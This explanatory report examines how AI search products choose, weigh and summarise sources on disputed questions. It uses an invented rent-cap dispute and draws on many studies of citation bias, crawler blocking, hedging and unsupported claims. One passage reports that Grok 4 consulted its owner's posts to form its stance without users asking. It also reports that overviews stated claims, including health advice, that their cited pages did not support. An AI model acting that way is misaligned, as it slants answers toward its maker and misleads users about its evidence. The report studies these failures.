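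Broad search terms reduce the influence of people's prior beliefs, but only to a limited extent. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people about their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Some used their own search terms, and the others used "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who started one point apart ended 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own terms and 0.55 points apart if they used the broad one.

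The main drawback of neutral wording is that it may match few of the relevant pages. In the simplified keyword search, "Eastmere limit on rent increases" would rank the council's page higher, because the landlords write "freeze" and the tenants write "protection". The summary would describe the rule correctly but might omit both sides' arguments.

Making a question neutral can also remove what the user wanted to know. If a landlord asks why the cap will reduce repairs, a general page about rent control may not answer the question. The query "How do rent caps affect repairs?" covers the landlord's concern without assuming that repairs will fall. Stafford doubts that search engines should remove every difference between opposite questions, because the wording of a question gives information about what the user wants. A debater who asks for the case against the cap should get arguments against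 it.

### Searching both opposing wordings

If a neutral query misses the arguments, the model should search in each side's own words and merge the results. For Eastmere, it could send "Eastmere rent freeze repairs builders" and "Eastmere rent protection tenants eviction". It would then remove duplicates and take the same number of pages from each list, alternating between them. The side that comes first should vary between summaries, because some models give early documents more weight.

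These two searches would find pages from both campaigns but could still miss the university review, which uses neither side's slogans. A third query, such as "rent control research housing supply", is needed to find it. Without the review, the summary will contain only the two campaigns' claims, with nothing to test them against.

Simply searching again does not have the same effect. In a small study of 130 people, Leung and Urminsky prompted half to run a second search of their own choosing, but that group's final beliefs followed their original ones as closely as those of people who searched once. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite search before they began worked better, cutting the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups roughly in half, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Stafford goes further and recommends actually asking whether the opposite is true.

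The search system can also broaden the results itself. In one experiment, Leung and Urminsky built a search page that alternated results for the user's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The 193 participants found the mixed results about as useful and relevant as ordinary ones, and those who saw the mixed results ended with a more favourable view of caffeine (4.72 against 4.22). In another experiment, 793 people questioned a chatbot about age and mental ability. They ended with more positive beliefs after using a version told to cover pros and cons than after using one told to give the most relevant answer, and they rated the two versions equally useful. Neither experiment measured whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

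The extra searches cost little. At Google's price for developers, three queries cost 4.2 cents, compared with 1.4 cents for one. The extra searches also take time and give the model more pages to fit into the same short text.

False balance is a more serious problem. Searching for each side of a question will nearly always turn up support for both, even when the question is whether the Earth is flat. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can expose some users to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen, such as the false claims about Barack Obama's birthplace. They also see no point in broadening a search for a simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. A tenant who only wants to know which buildings the Eastmere cap covers does not need a broader search either.

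### Naming a false premise

Some questions assume something untrue, and searching for both sides would treat the error as a reasonable position. For example, "Why did Eastmere freeze all rents?" is mistaken because the council only limited increases, and only in older buildings. The model should check the assumption with a query such as "Eastmere rent cap full text" and begin the summary by correcting it: "Eastmere did not freeze all rents. Landlords of older buildings can still raise them by up to 3% a year." The summary can then give the council's reasons for the limit and the objections to it.

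A correction needs evidence. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam argue that people who look up a conspiracy theory need factual and logical arguments against it, which a label alone does not provide. In Eastmere, a link to the text of the rule would be enough evidence.

Unlike the other two remedies, this one requires the system to decide what is false, and it can get that wrong. "Why will the rent cap hurt Eastmere?" contains a prediction that many landlords believe and that the university review partly supports, since fewer homes came up for rent in other cities. Calling that prediction a false premise would favor the tenants. The model should instead describe the harm as disputed and give the evidence for and against it. It should correct a claim outright only when a reliable source clearly contradicts it. If it finds no such source, it should tell the reader that it could not confirm the assumption.

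## Selecting the sources

Even a well-worded query finds only pages the search system can reach, and the summary uses only some of those. For a page to appear as a source, someone has to publish it, its owner has to allow the system's crawler, the search engine has to rank it high enough, the model has to pick it from the results, and the finished summary has to cite it.

| Filter | Possible skew | What could happen in Eastmere |
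|---|---|---|
| Publication | Organised groups write more than unorganised ones | Tenants outside the union have no page at all |
| Crawler access | Publishers that charge readers or block AI systems drop out | The *Courier* report is missing |
| Ranking | Popular sites and pages that match the query come first | The university review ranks too low |
| The model's choice | Familiar names may beat unfamiliar ones | The model prefers a national newspaper's page on rent control to the tenants' union post |
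| Citation | The links may not show everything the model used | The summary repeats a point from the union but links only to the council |

It helps to keep the stages separate. Suppose, for example, that 40 web pages argue about rent caps, 20 in favor and 20 against.

| Stage | For landlords | For tenants | Landlords' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Open to the crawler | 18 | 12 | 60% |
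| In the top ten results | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Picked by the model | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Cited | 3 | 1 | 75% |

In this example, blocked crawlers caused 10 of the 25 percentage points of lean, and the last step caused the other 15. Someone who saw only the four citations might blame the model for all 25. Auditors of real products seldom have the data for the middle rows, because companies usually show outsiders only the citations.

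### Publishers that block AI systems

Many news publishers block AI systems, partly because people who read a summary may never visit the page that earns advertising and subscription money. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages, not only from training on them. A paywall can hide only part of an article if the system can still read the free opening paragraphs.

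*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues) compared three Google products on 11,500 queries in December 2025. It recorded the first page of ordinary search results, any AI Overview above it, and the sources that Gemini 2.5 Flash cited when it answered the same query with Google search switched on. Twenty-one well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, each appeared for at least 20 queries in both the ordinary results and the overviews, but Gemini never cited any of them. All 21 had used a setting called Google-Extended to refuse Gemini.

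That setting does not apply to AI Overviews. For reasons that are unclear, the overviews still cited sites with the block less often than ordinary search did, even after the researchers adjusted for each site's popularity and subject.

Blocking can also lower the quality of the sources that remain available. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research finding that reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation. Campaign groups have good reason to allow crawlers, since they want as many people as possible to see their arguments. Without the *Courier* report, an Eastmere summary would have to rely on the campaigns' own pages to describe the dispute.

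### How far the sources differ from ordinary search results

Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. On the 7,439 queries for which all three products returned sources, the average overlap with ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. The lists had about nine pages each, so a score of 0.18 means roughly three pages in common. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less with each other, at 0.11, although a Gemini model writes both.

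Random variation explains only part of the difference. In a test of 100 queries, repeating a search gave an overlap of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Two neighbours who ask Gemini the same question about the rent cap may therefore get summaries based on noticeably different pages.

Other companies' products also differ from ordinary search. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for 1,000 rankings of consumer products and services, and compared the websites each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten. The overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. Shopping questions may be a poor guide to politics. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on a much broader set of 55,936 queries,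 most of them based on trending topics, and found a similar divide. Of all the websites, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in the AI answers.

Two lists of sources can share no pages and still have the same balance of views, so low overlap is not evidence of slant. The kinds of publisher cited matter more. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the first source listed came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions.

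The researchers then asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for. AI Overviews cited congress.gov, the official record of legislation, for 47 percentage points fewer of these queries than ordinary search did, and Gemini for 52 points fewer. Gemini used Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, more. A reader who relies on Gemini is therefore more likely to get a secondhand account of a politician's record than the record itself.

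Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publishers for credibility and political lean, had rated about half the sources for these queries. Of the rated sources, 10.6% had questionable credibility in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews is too small to worry most readers.

### The name of the outlet or the content of the article

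Once the system has a list of results, the model can still favour some of them. The most careful test of this step is in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They built a dataset, AllSides-2024, from AllSides, a website that labels US news by political lean. It has 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Three people judged a sample of 50 pairs and found the two articles equally relevant to the question in 94% of them.

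Five models answered each question from its two articles, with citations. The researchers ran everything in both orders to cancel any advantage of coming first. They then calculated a citation preference index:

index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100

Zero means an even split, and 100 means that the model cited only left-leaning articles.

| Model | Index | Left-leaning share of citations |
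|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 55.3% |

All five leaned left by a modest but statistically reliable margin. Six ordinary retrieval programs scored between −2.84 and +1.64 on the same pairs. These were research programs that match text to a query, so the comparison does not show that AI products lean further left than Google or Bing.

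Most of the models' lean to the left came from the outlets' names. When Dai and colleagues removed the names, the preference shrank considerably, though a slight lean to the left remained. When they swapped the names, so that the left-leaning article appeared to come from the right-leaning outlet and vice versa, the preference shifted by about the same amount again, and the models tended to favour the right-leaning text under the left-leaning name.

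A further test suggests why. GPT-4o correctly identified articles as left-leaning or right-leaning 99.8% of the time when it saw only the outlet's name, but only 64% of the time when it saw only the text. Guessing would give 50%.

Dai and colleagues told the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased. In a second version, they told the models to analyse each article's possible bias first. The lean to the left grew in nearly all cases.

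Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences in twelve models, two of which Dai and colleagues had also tested. Khan's team showed each model two versions of a story with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings of outlets resembled one another. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. With real articles from AllSides, most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and telling them to ignore the source made little difference.

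A model's stated preferences are also a poor guide to the sources it chooses. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini directly, it seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between sources, it gave more weight to those with more followers.

The pattern also appears in *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), in which models had a list of ten outlets to cite. They cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most, and the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* and Fox News least. The lean was clear in ChatGPT and Claude, but 99.4% of Gemini's citations went to sources outside the list.

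These experiments are good evidence that a source's name influences whether a model chooses it. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current products, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and a real search returns more than two pages. They also don't show what the models respond to in a name. A model that prefers Reuters to a little-known partisan site may be reacting to reputation, which is often a sensible reason to choose a source.

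### What models choose when the question is about a party

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) looked at who publishes the pages that models cite when answering questions about politics. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, about the positions of five US and eight Japanese parties. They collected 3,861 answers on 11 topics, such as economic regulation.

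The models relied on very different kinds of publishers. In the US, 67.2% of GPT-5's citations went to the website of the party in question, compared with 16.5% of Claude's. Claude relied mainly on news media and other organisations (59.3%). Of the three, only Gemini made much use of social platforms and other sites where anyone can publish (12.9%). Another 12.4% of its citations went to rival parties' websites.

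The party in the question mattered just as much:

| Share of citations to the party's own website | Republican Party | Four other US parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's answers about the Republicans mostly use other people's descriptions of the party, while its answers about the other parties mostly use those parties' descriptions of themselves. Parties describe themselves with more sympathy and less scrutiny than outsiders do, so a comparison that mixes the two kinds of description could be slanted even if every statement in it were accurate.

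Mochizuki and Noguchi present this as a difference between governing and opposition parties. But their US comparison is between the Republicans and a group made up of the Democrats and three small parties, which newspapers write little about. The difference could be due to size, power or something particular to the Republicans. It was weaker in Japan, where the study covered two governing parties and six others.

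The researchers also gave the models profiles of a progressive, a conservative and someone with no political knowledge, and the mix of publishers hardly changed. This is reassuring about personalisation, but every user asked the same questions, so the result does not cover people who word their questions to fit their beliefs.

To separate the effect of the search from the model's choice of sources, Mochizuki and Noguchi compared the citations with the top ten results from Brave's search engine. When Claude answered questions about the Republicans, the share of party pages among its citations differed from Brave's by only 0.3 percentage points on average, so the search results seem to have determined that share. GPT-5's share differed by 22 points for the Republicans and 39 for the others. It evidently searched or chose sources differently, though Brave is only a stand-in for whatever engine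 GPT-5 uses.

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released its chatbot Grok 4, users asked it which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Grok displays some of its steps, so users could see how it selected sources. On several occasions, it searched X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns xAI, although the users had not mentioned him. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The company changed Grok's instructions.

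The model wrote a query that could return only one person's views, so neither the ranking nor a blocked crawler can explain that choice. It would also have been hard to discover from citations alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the earlier Grok 3 cited no website in 82% of its responses.

### Pages written by AI and pages written for AI

Some of the cited pages are themselves written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different pages cited in the answers. They were able to extract the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. About 16% of those pages appeared to be AI-written.

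| Product | Cited pages that appeared to be AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true figures may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Nearly all of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, so a reader is most likely to encounter them on unfamiliar sites.

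An AI-written page can be accurate and fair, but several such pages may look like independent sources while sharing the slant of the model that wrote them. Any such slant adds to the shared bias b in the averaging formula.

Publishers also adapt their pages to attract AI citations, which is called generative engine optimisation. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a market of companies that sell visibility in AI answers and have raised millions of dollars from investors. They warn that small changes in what a system retrieves can redirect many users' attention at once. They also note that search pages label advertisements, whereas promotion inside a retrieved source reaches the reader as ordinary evidence.

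Most of their examples concern products, but a campaign could buy the same service. If the Eastmere landlords' association can afford it and the tenants' union cannot, the mix of sources could favour the landlords even if the model is unbiased.

### What a lean among the cited outlets means

Zhang and colleagues scored the political lean of cited websites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All six AI products averaged below zero, as did Google and Bing. AI search therefore leans left on this scale, but its lean is not clearly different from that of ordinary search. Gemini stood out for citing far-left sites, which made up 6.4% of its rated sources.

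People explain such a lean in at least three ways, and each explanation needs its own comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model favours one side | The same articles with the outlets' names hidden or swapped |
| The outlets on one side have better reliability ratings | Outlets with equal ratings and opposite leans |
| Most of the available pages lean that way | All accessible pages on the subject, or ordinary search results for the same query |

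Dai and colleagues made the first comparison and found a preference for left-leaning names. They did not match the outlets for reliability, so they cannot say how much of the preference is partisan. Zhang and colleagues made a version of the third, and their result suggests that much of the lean is already present in search results. Neither study made the second comparison, which the two political camps would argue about most. Many conservatives would object that the organisations that rate reliability lean left, so matching on their ratings would build the bias into the test. But without some measure of reliability, an auditor would have to treat careful and careless newspapers the same.

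Counting differently can even reverse the direction of a result. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Automated browsers in five European countries and 15 US counties sent neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers counted which parties and politicians appeared in the headlines and web addresses on 4,358 pages of results. They also collected about 200 answers from Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not.

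In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The researchers then compared Google's mentions with three baselines:

| Baseline | Radical right's share of Google's mentions, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Results of the previous election | 32 percentage points higher |
| Current polls | 30 points higher |
| Coverage in popular news media | 17 points higher |

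News coverage accounts for nearly half of the excess over the polls, because journalists were already writing about the radical right out of proportion to its support. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than expected from polls and past election results, but no more than the media did. In the US, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters (62% without the economy), while the other engines were more balanced.

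These findings are compatible with the left lean that Zhang and colleagues measured. If a left-leaning newspaper criticizes a far-right party, Zhang and colleagues count the article as a left-leaning source, while Damião and colleagues count it as attention for the far right. Damião and colleagues did not record whether the mentions were friendly. They argue that visibility can influence votes whatever the tone, which is a reason to check which subjects a summary covers as well as which outlets it uses. They have much less evidence on chatbots than on search engines.

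### Rules for choosing sources

A developer, or a person who assembles the pages by hand, can set a rule in advance, such as a quota that takes the same number of pages from each side. A quota removed much of the slant in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it creates false balance on settled questions of fact. It also forces every dispute into a fixed set of sides, which leaves out people like a small Eastmere landlord who supports the cap.

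Sorting the pages is also difficult. GPT-4o's 64% accuracy on article text suggests that an automatic quota would mostly sort by outlet name, but a right-leaning newspaper sometimes publishes a left-leaning article. For a local dispute, it is safer for a person to read the pages and label each by its argument.

A reliability threshold admits only publishers above a certain rating. This keeps out careless sites and many AI-written pages, but it also removes publishers that nobody has rated. About half of the sources in Grossman and colleagues' political queries were unrated, and the *Courier* and the tenants' union probably would be too. Wikipedia, the most-cited website in Zhang and colleagues' data, scored −0.9 on the credibility scale they used, which runs from −10 to +10, so a threshold at the midpoint would exclude it. If one side's outlets have lower ratings on average, a threshold will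 also shift the political mix of sources. A developer who uses a threshold should publish the list of excluded outlets so that both sides can dispute it.

A third rule puts primary documents first, such as the text of a law, the record of a vote or a party's own programme. It suits questions about what someone decided or promised, and it avoids a journalist's framing, but it gives up independent scrutiny. The landlords' statement is the best source for what the landlords believe, but a poor one for whether builders will leave. Applying the rule to only one side, as GPT-5 in effect did with US parties, weakens the comparison between the sides.

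Hiding outlets' names from the model would reduce its preference for familiar outlets. Dai and colleagues advise against this because names help a model distinguish reputable journalism from unreliable pages. A developer could address this by screening the publishers first, hiding their names while the model chooses among the remaining pages, and restoring the names for the citations. Nobody appears to have tested this on a live product.

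Each rule works better when applied to the type of claim it suits. For Eastmere, the summary should take the 3% limit and the vote from the council's page, and each campaign's reasons from that campaign's pages, using the same number of pages for both campaigns. For the claim that fewer homes will come up for rent, it should rely on the university review or research of similar quality, however many campaign pages repeat or deny the claim. If the *Courier* blocks the system, the summary should state that the system could not use the local newspaper's report, because readers cannot learn that from the links.

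## Writing one text from several sources

Suppose the search has gone well and the model has all five Eastmere pages. It could still write this paragraph:

> Eastmere's council narrowly voted to limit yearly rent increases to 3% in older buildings. Owners will put off repairs and builders will go elsewhere. In other cities with rent caps, fewer homes came up for rent. The tenants' union claims that the rule offers "protection from eviction".

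Each sentence has support in at least one of the pages, and the summary mentions both campaigns, but most readers would still conclude that the cap is a mistake. The slant comes from four decisions the model makes after it has its sources.

| Decision | What the paragraph does | A fairer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims to keep | Gives one finding of the university review and omits the other, that sitting tenants stayed longer | Give both findings |
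| Whose words to use | States the landlords' forecast as its own, but puts the union's in quotation marks | Attribute both |
| How to report disagreement | Never explains what the two groups disagree about | Name the disputed effects |
| How sure to sound | "Will" for the landlords, "claims" for the union | "Expects" for both |

The opposite choices would turn the same pages into a paragraph that favours the tenants. Checking each sentence against the sources would not reveal the slant in either version.

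### Neutral summaries of left, centre and right reports

To study which claims and words models use, researchers have given them several reports of one event. For *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides. Each set has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning report of the same event, and a neutral summary by AllSides' writers that serves as the reference answer.

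Lee and colleagues distinguish lexical bias, in the choice of words, from informational bias, in the choice of facts. After a fatal shooting in Portland, one headline used the words "suspect" and "protester", while another used "gunman" and "victim". When President Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, the right-leaning headline added the administration's explanation that it was worried about corruption.

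To score a summary, the researchers take the words that do not appear in the AllSides version, keep those that a dictionary rates as clearly positive or negative, and add up their emotional intensity. Excluding the expert's words means that a summary about a riot is not penalized for using the word "riot". In a test on 50 pairs of summaries, the score matched the majority of human judges on which summary was more biased 80% of the time. But the score measures only emotive wording, so a calm summary that left out the tenants could still get a perfect result.

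*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) also addresses the choice of facts. The system finds the events in each article and labels any moral judgement about them, such as harm or fairness. It links events within an article by time, cause or containment, and marks where different articles report the same event. The model then receives this graph of events along with the articles.

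In one example, three articles reported that a federal court had refused to reinstate Trump's travel ban. Without the map, the model Llama-2 left out the refusal and repeated the left-leaning article's point that Trump was challenging a constitutional check. With the map, it reported the refusal and dropped that point. Human judges also preferred the summaries written with the map:

| Human rating (100 is best) | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with map | GPT-4 |
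|---|---|---|---|
| Free of loaded wording | 83 | 91 | 81 |
| Free of slanted information | 85 | 90 | 79 |
| Free of invented content | 68 | 84 | 90 |

GPT-4's summaries had the least invented content but the most slant. The comparison is uneven, because Lei and Huang had trained Llama-2 on the AllSides summaries and gave GPT-4 only instructions. A single example can also reduce slant. When they showed GPT-3.5 one set of articles with its neutral summary, an automatic score for slanted content fell from 77 to 44. The score fell to 32 when they had the model work out the event map before summarizing.

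For Eastmere, such a map would show that four pages mention the new rule, while only the landlords' association predicts that builders will leave. That helps a model decide which claims to attribute to a source. The model should not drop every claim that appears on only one page, though, because the findings on other cities appear only in the university review.

The widest comparison of models is by Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*. They built a dataset called FairNews, in which every event has articles from left, centre and right, and had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarise each event. They scored the summaries in five ways:

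| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Neutralisation | The share of sentences with a neutral tone |
| Equal fairness | The gap between the most and least represented political position |
| Ratio fairness | The political mix of the summary and that of the articles |
| Entity coverage | How many of the people, places and organisations in the articles the summary also names |
| Entity sentiment | The attitude of the summary and of the articles to the two most prominent names |

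The second and third measures can conflict. If four of six articles lean right, a summary that splits its sentences evenly between the two sides scores well on equal fairness and badly on ratio fairness. Neither measure accounts for which side has better evidence.

Larger models were not consistently fairer. The best balance came from middle-sized versions of Gemma (12 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion in the largest version), Llama (8 billion, compared with 70 billion) and Qwen (7 billion, compared with 72 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. No family did best on all five measures. The models tended to give too little room to centrist views and too much to partisan ones.

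Asking for fairness had mixed results. A prompt with step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement, but in all three families the fairness prompts reduced the number of people and organisations that the summaries named. An Eastmere summary written with such a prompt might therefore omit the one tenant the *Courier* quotes. No prompt much changed the attitude towards the people named. The order of the articles had no significant effect, unlike in the experiments that estimated position weights from multiple-choice answers.

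Programs assigned all these scores, and each article's political label came from its publisher. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi left out commercial models because of cost. Their result is good evidence against assuming that a bigger model will be fairer, but it does not show how the models behind current search products compare.

### How evenly a summary uses its sources

A summary can cite a page but take almost nothing from it. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this in real products in *Answer Bubbles*. They sent four systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The systems were GPT-4o mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google search.

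The three systems that use the web drew on different sources.

| | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer or results page | 3 (median) | 7 (mean) | 9 to 10 |
| Queries with a Wikipedia link | 49% | 28% | 81% |
| Encyclopedias and reference sites, share of links | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News outlets, share of links | 7.2% | about 2% | about 2% |
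| Social media and forums, share of links | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries, which may lower its Wikipedia figure. Among each system's 100 most-cited websites, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%, while GPT overlapped with each of them by about 25%. Two people who ask GPT and Google the same question can therefore get answers from largely separate parts of the web without noticing.

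To measure how much each source contributed, the researchers took 1,100 queries per system and split every summary into single facts. They divided the cited pages into blocks of about 100 words, and a program estimated the probability that each block supported each fact. A page's coverage score is the average of its probabilities. A summary's unevenness is the average distance between its pages' scores and their mean. If three pages score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5 and the unevenness is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 0.13.

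AI Overviews were slightly more uneven than GPT with search (0.177 against 0.164). They also had lower average coverage (0.447 against 0.500), although they cited nearly twice as many pages in this sample. The researchers then checked which kinds of page scored above or below the other sources in the same answer:

| Kind of cited page | GPT with search (percentage points) | AI Overviews (percentage points) |
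|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | Hardly any cited | −22.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |

The systems cite Wikipedia most often, and their summaries also match it more closely than they match other sources. AI Overviews link to forums such as Reddit but match them less closely, so the list of sources looks broader than the text is.

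These scores do not show where the model found a fact. A long Wikipedia article that contains most of the facts in an answer will score well even if the model took them from another page. Forum posts tend to be short, which may partly explain their low score. For a question about a date or a place, it is usually sensible to rely more on an encyclopedia than on a forum.

The pattern is more worrying for a local dispute. The tenants' union post is probably much shorter than the university review, and an AI Overview might also play down the landlords' statement because its tone is negative. The overview could link to both campaigns but give them little of its text.

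### How sure the summary sounds

Huang and colleagues also counted words that express doubt, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words that express certainty, such as "always" and "never".

| Share of all words | GPT without search | GPT with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of certainty to doubt | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

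Compared with GPT's answers from memory, hedging fell by 40% when the same model used search and by 60% in AI Overviews. Words of certainty fell by less, roughly 30% and 50%, so the balance shifted towards certainty. The researchers describe this as removing doubt while preserving confidence, which is a little too strong given that both fell.

The 40% figure is better evidence about search because only the search tool changed in that comparison. The 60% figure also reflects a different company's model and a terser style, with sentences averaging about 11 words rather than 16.

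Less hedging is sometimes appropriate. The questions were mostly factual and dated from around 2018, and hedging is less necessary when the model has a page containing the answer. The study reports no comparison of hedging in the summaries and in the cited pages, so it cannot show that the summaries hedged less than their sources. It also tested a small GPT model and did not ask readers for their reactions.

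On disputed questions, however, dropping one word can change a claim. If the university review had concluded that caps "may" reduce the supply of homes, "rent caps reduce supply" would overstate it. The simplest rule is to keep the source's degree of certainty for each claim. A general request for caution is less precise. *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, includes a prompt to be cautious, hedge accordingly and consider all perspectives. A model that applied it too broadly might hedge the seven-to-six vote as well as the forecast about repairs.

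### Claims that the cited pages do not support

Citations should let a reader catch a dropped "may" or a misplaced forecast, but only if the linked pages contain what the summary attributes to them. Xu and colleagues tested whether they do in Google's AI Overviews. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with every cited page it could read.

| Result | Share of claims |
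|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% |

About one claim in nine therefore lacked proper support, or roughly 1.4 of the 13 claims in an average overview. However, 42% of the overviews had no such claims, and the rest averaged about 2.5.

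The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. Unsupported claims can still be true. Political overviews did better than average, with support for 93.7% of claims, though there were only 162 of them.

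A cited site's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched its content, so using more credible sources would not solve the problem.

A later study of health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support. The researchers sent 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

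Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions than Xu and colleagues, and a different checking program. They also seem to have compared each statement only with the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview. Readers will usually click the attached link, so one claim in nine is probably too low an estimate of how often a click fails to confirm a sentence.

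Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews without citations did about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them (40.4% of the available points against 39.2%). The model may have written mostly from memory, or written the answer first and then looked for matching links, but the researchers could not tell which. In either case, a link would lead to a similar claim, but not necessarily to the place where the model got it.

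It is therefore only partly true that citations make a summary checkable. A reader can test any one claim by opening its link, but a link alone is weak evidence that the claim is right. A reader in Eastmere with time to check only one claim should choose the one that would most affect their opinion of the cap, and see whether the linked page makes that claim with the same degree of certainty.

### Recognising the kind of disagreement

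The right response to contradictory sources depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five situations. The Eastmere cases here are invented.

| Situation | Suitable response | Eastmere case |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer plainly | Every page that states the limit gives 3% |
| Answers that fit together | Combine them without presenting a debate | Whether a rent can rise by 5% depends on the building's age |
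| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Whether the cap is worth its costs |
| Outdated information | Use the latest figure, and perhaps mention the old one | An early article gives the draft limit of 2% |
| Misinformation | Disregard the false source | A blog reports that the council froze all rents |

The researchers collected 458 questions with web search results, and specialists labelled the kind of conflict, if any, in each set of results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to conflicting opinions only 36.2% of the time. It usually gave a single view, or several views with a strong bias towards one. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model first had to name the kind of conflict, and to 87.9% when the researchers supplied the correct label. Naming the conflict first slightly harmed answers to questions without one, where suitable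 responses fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100.

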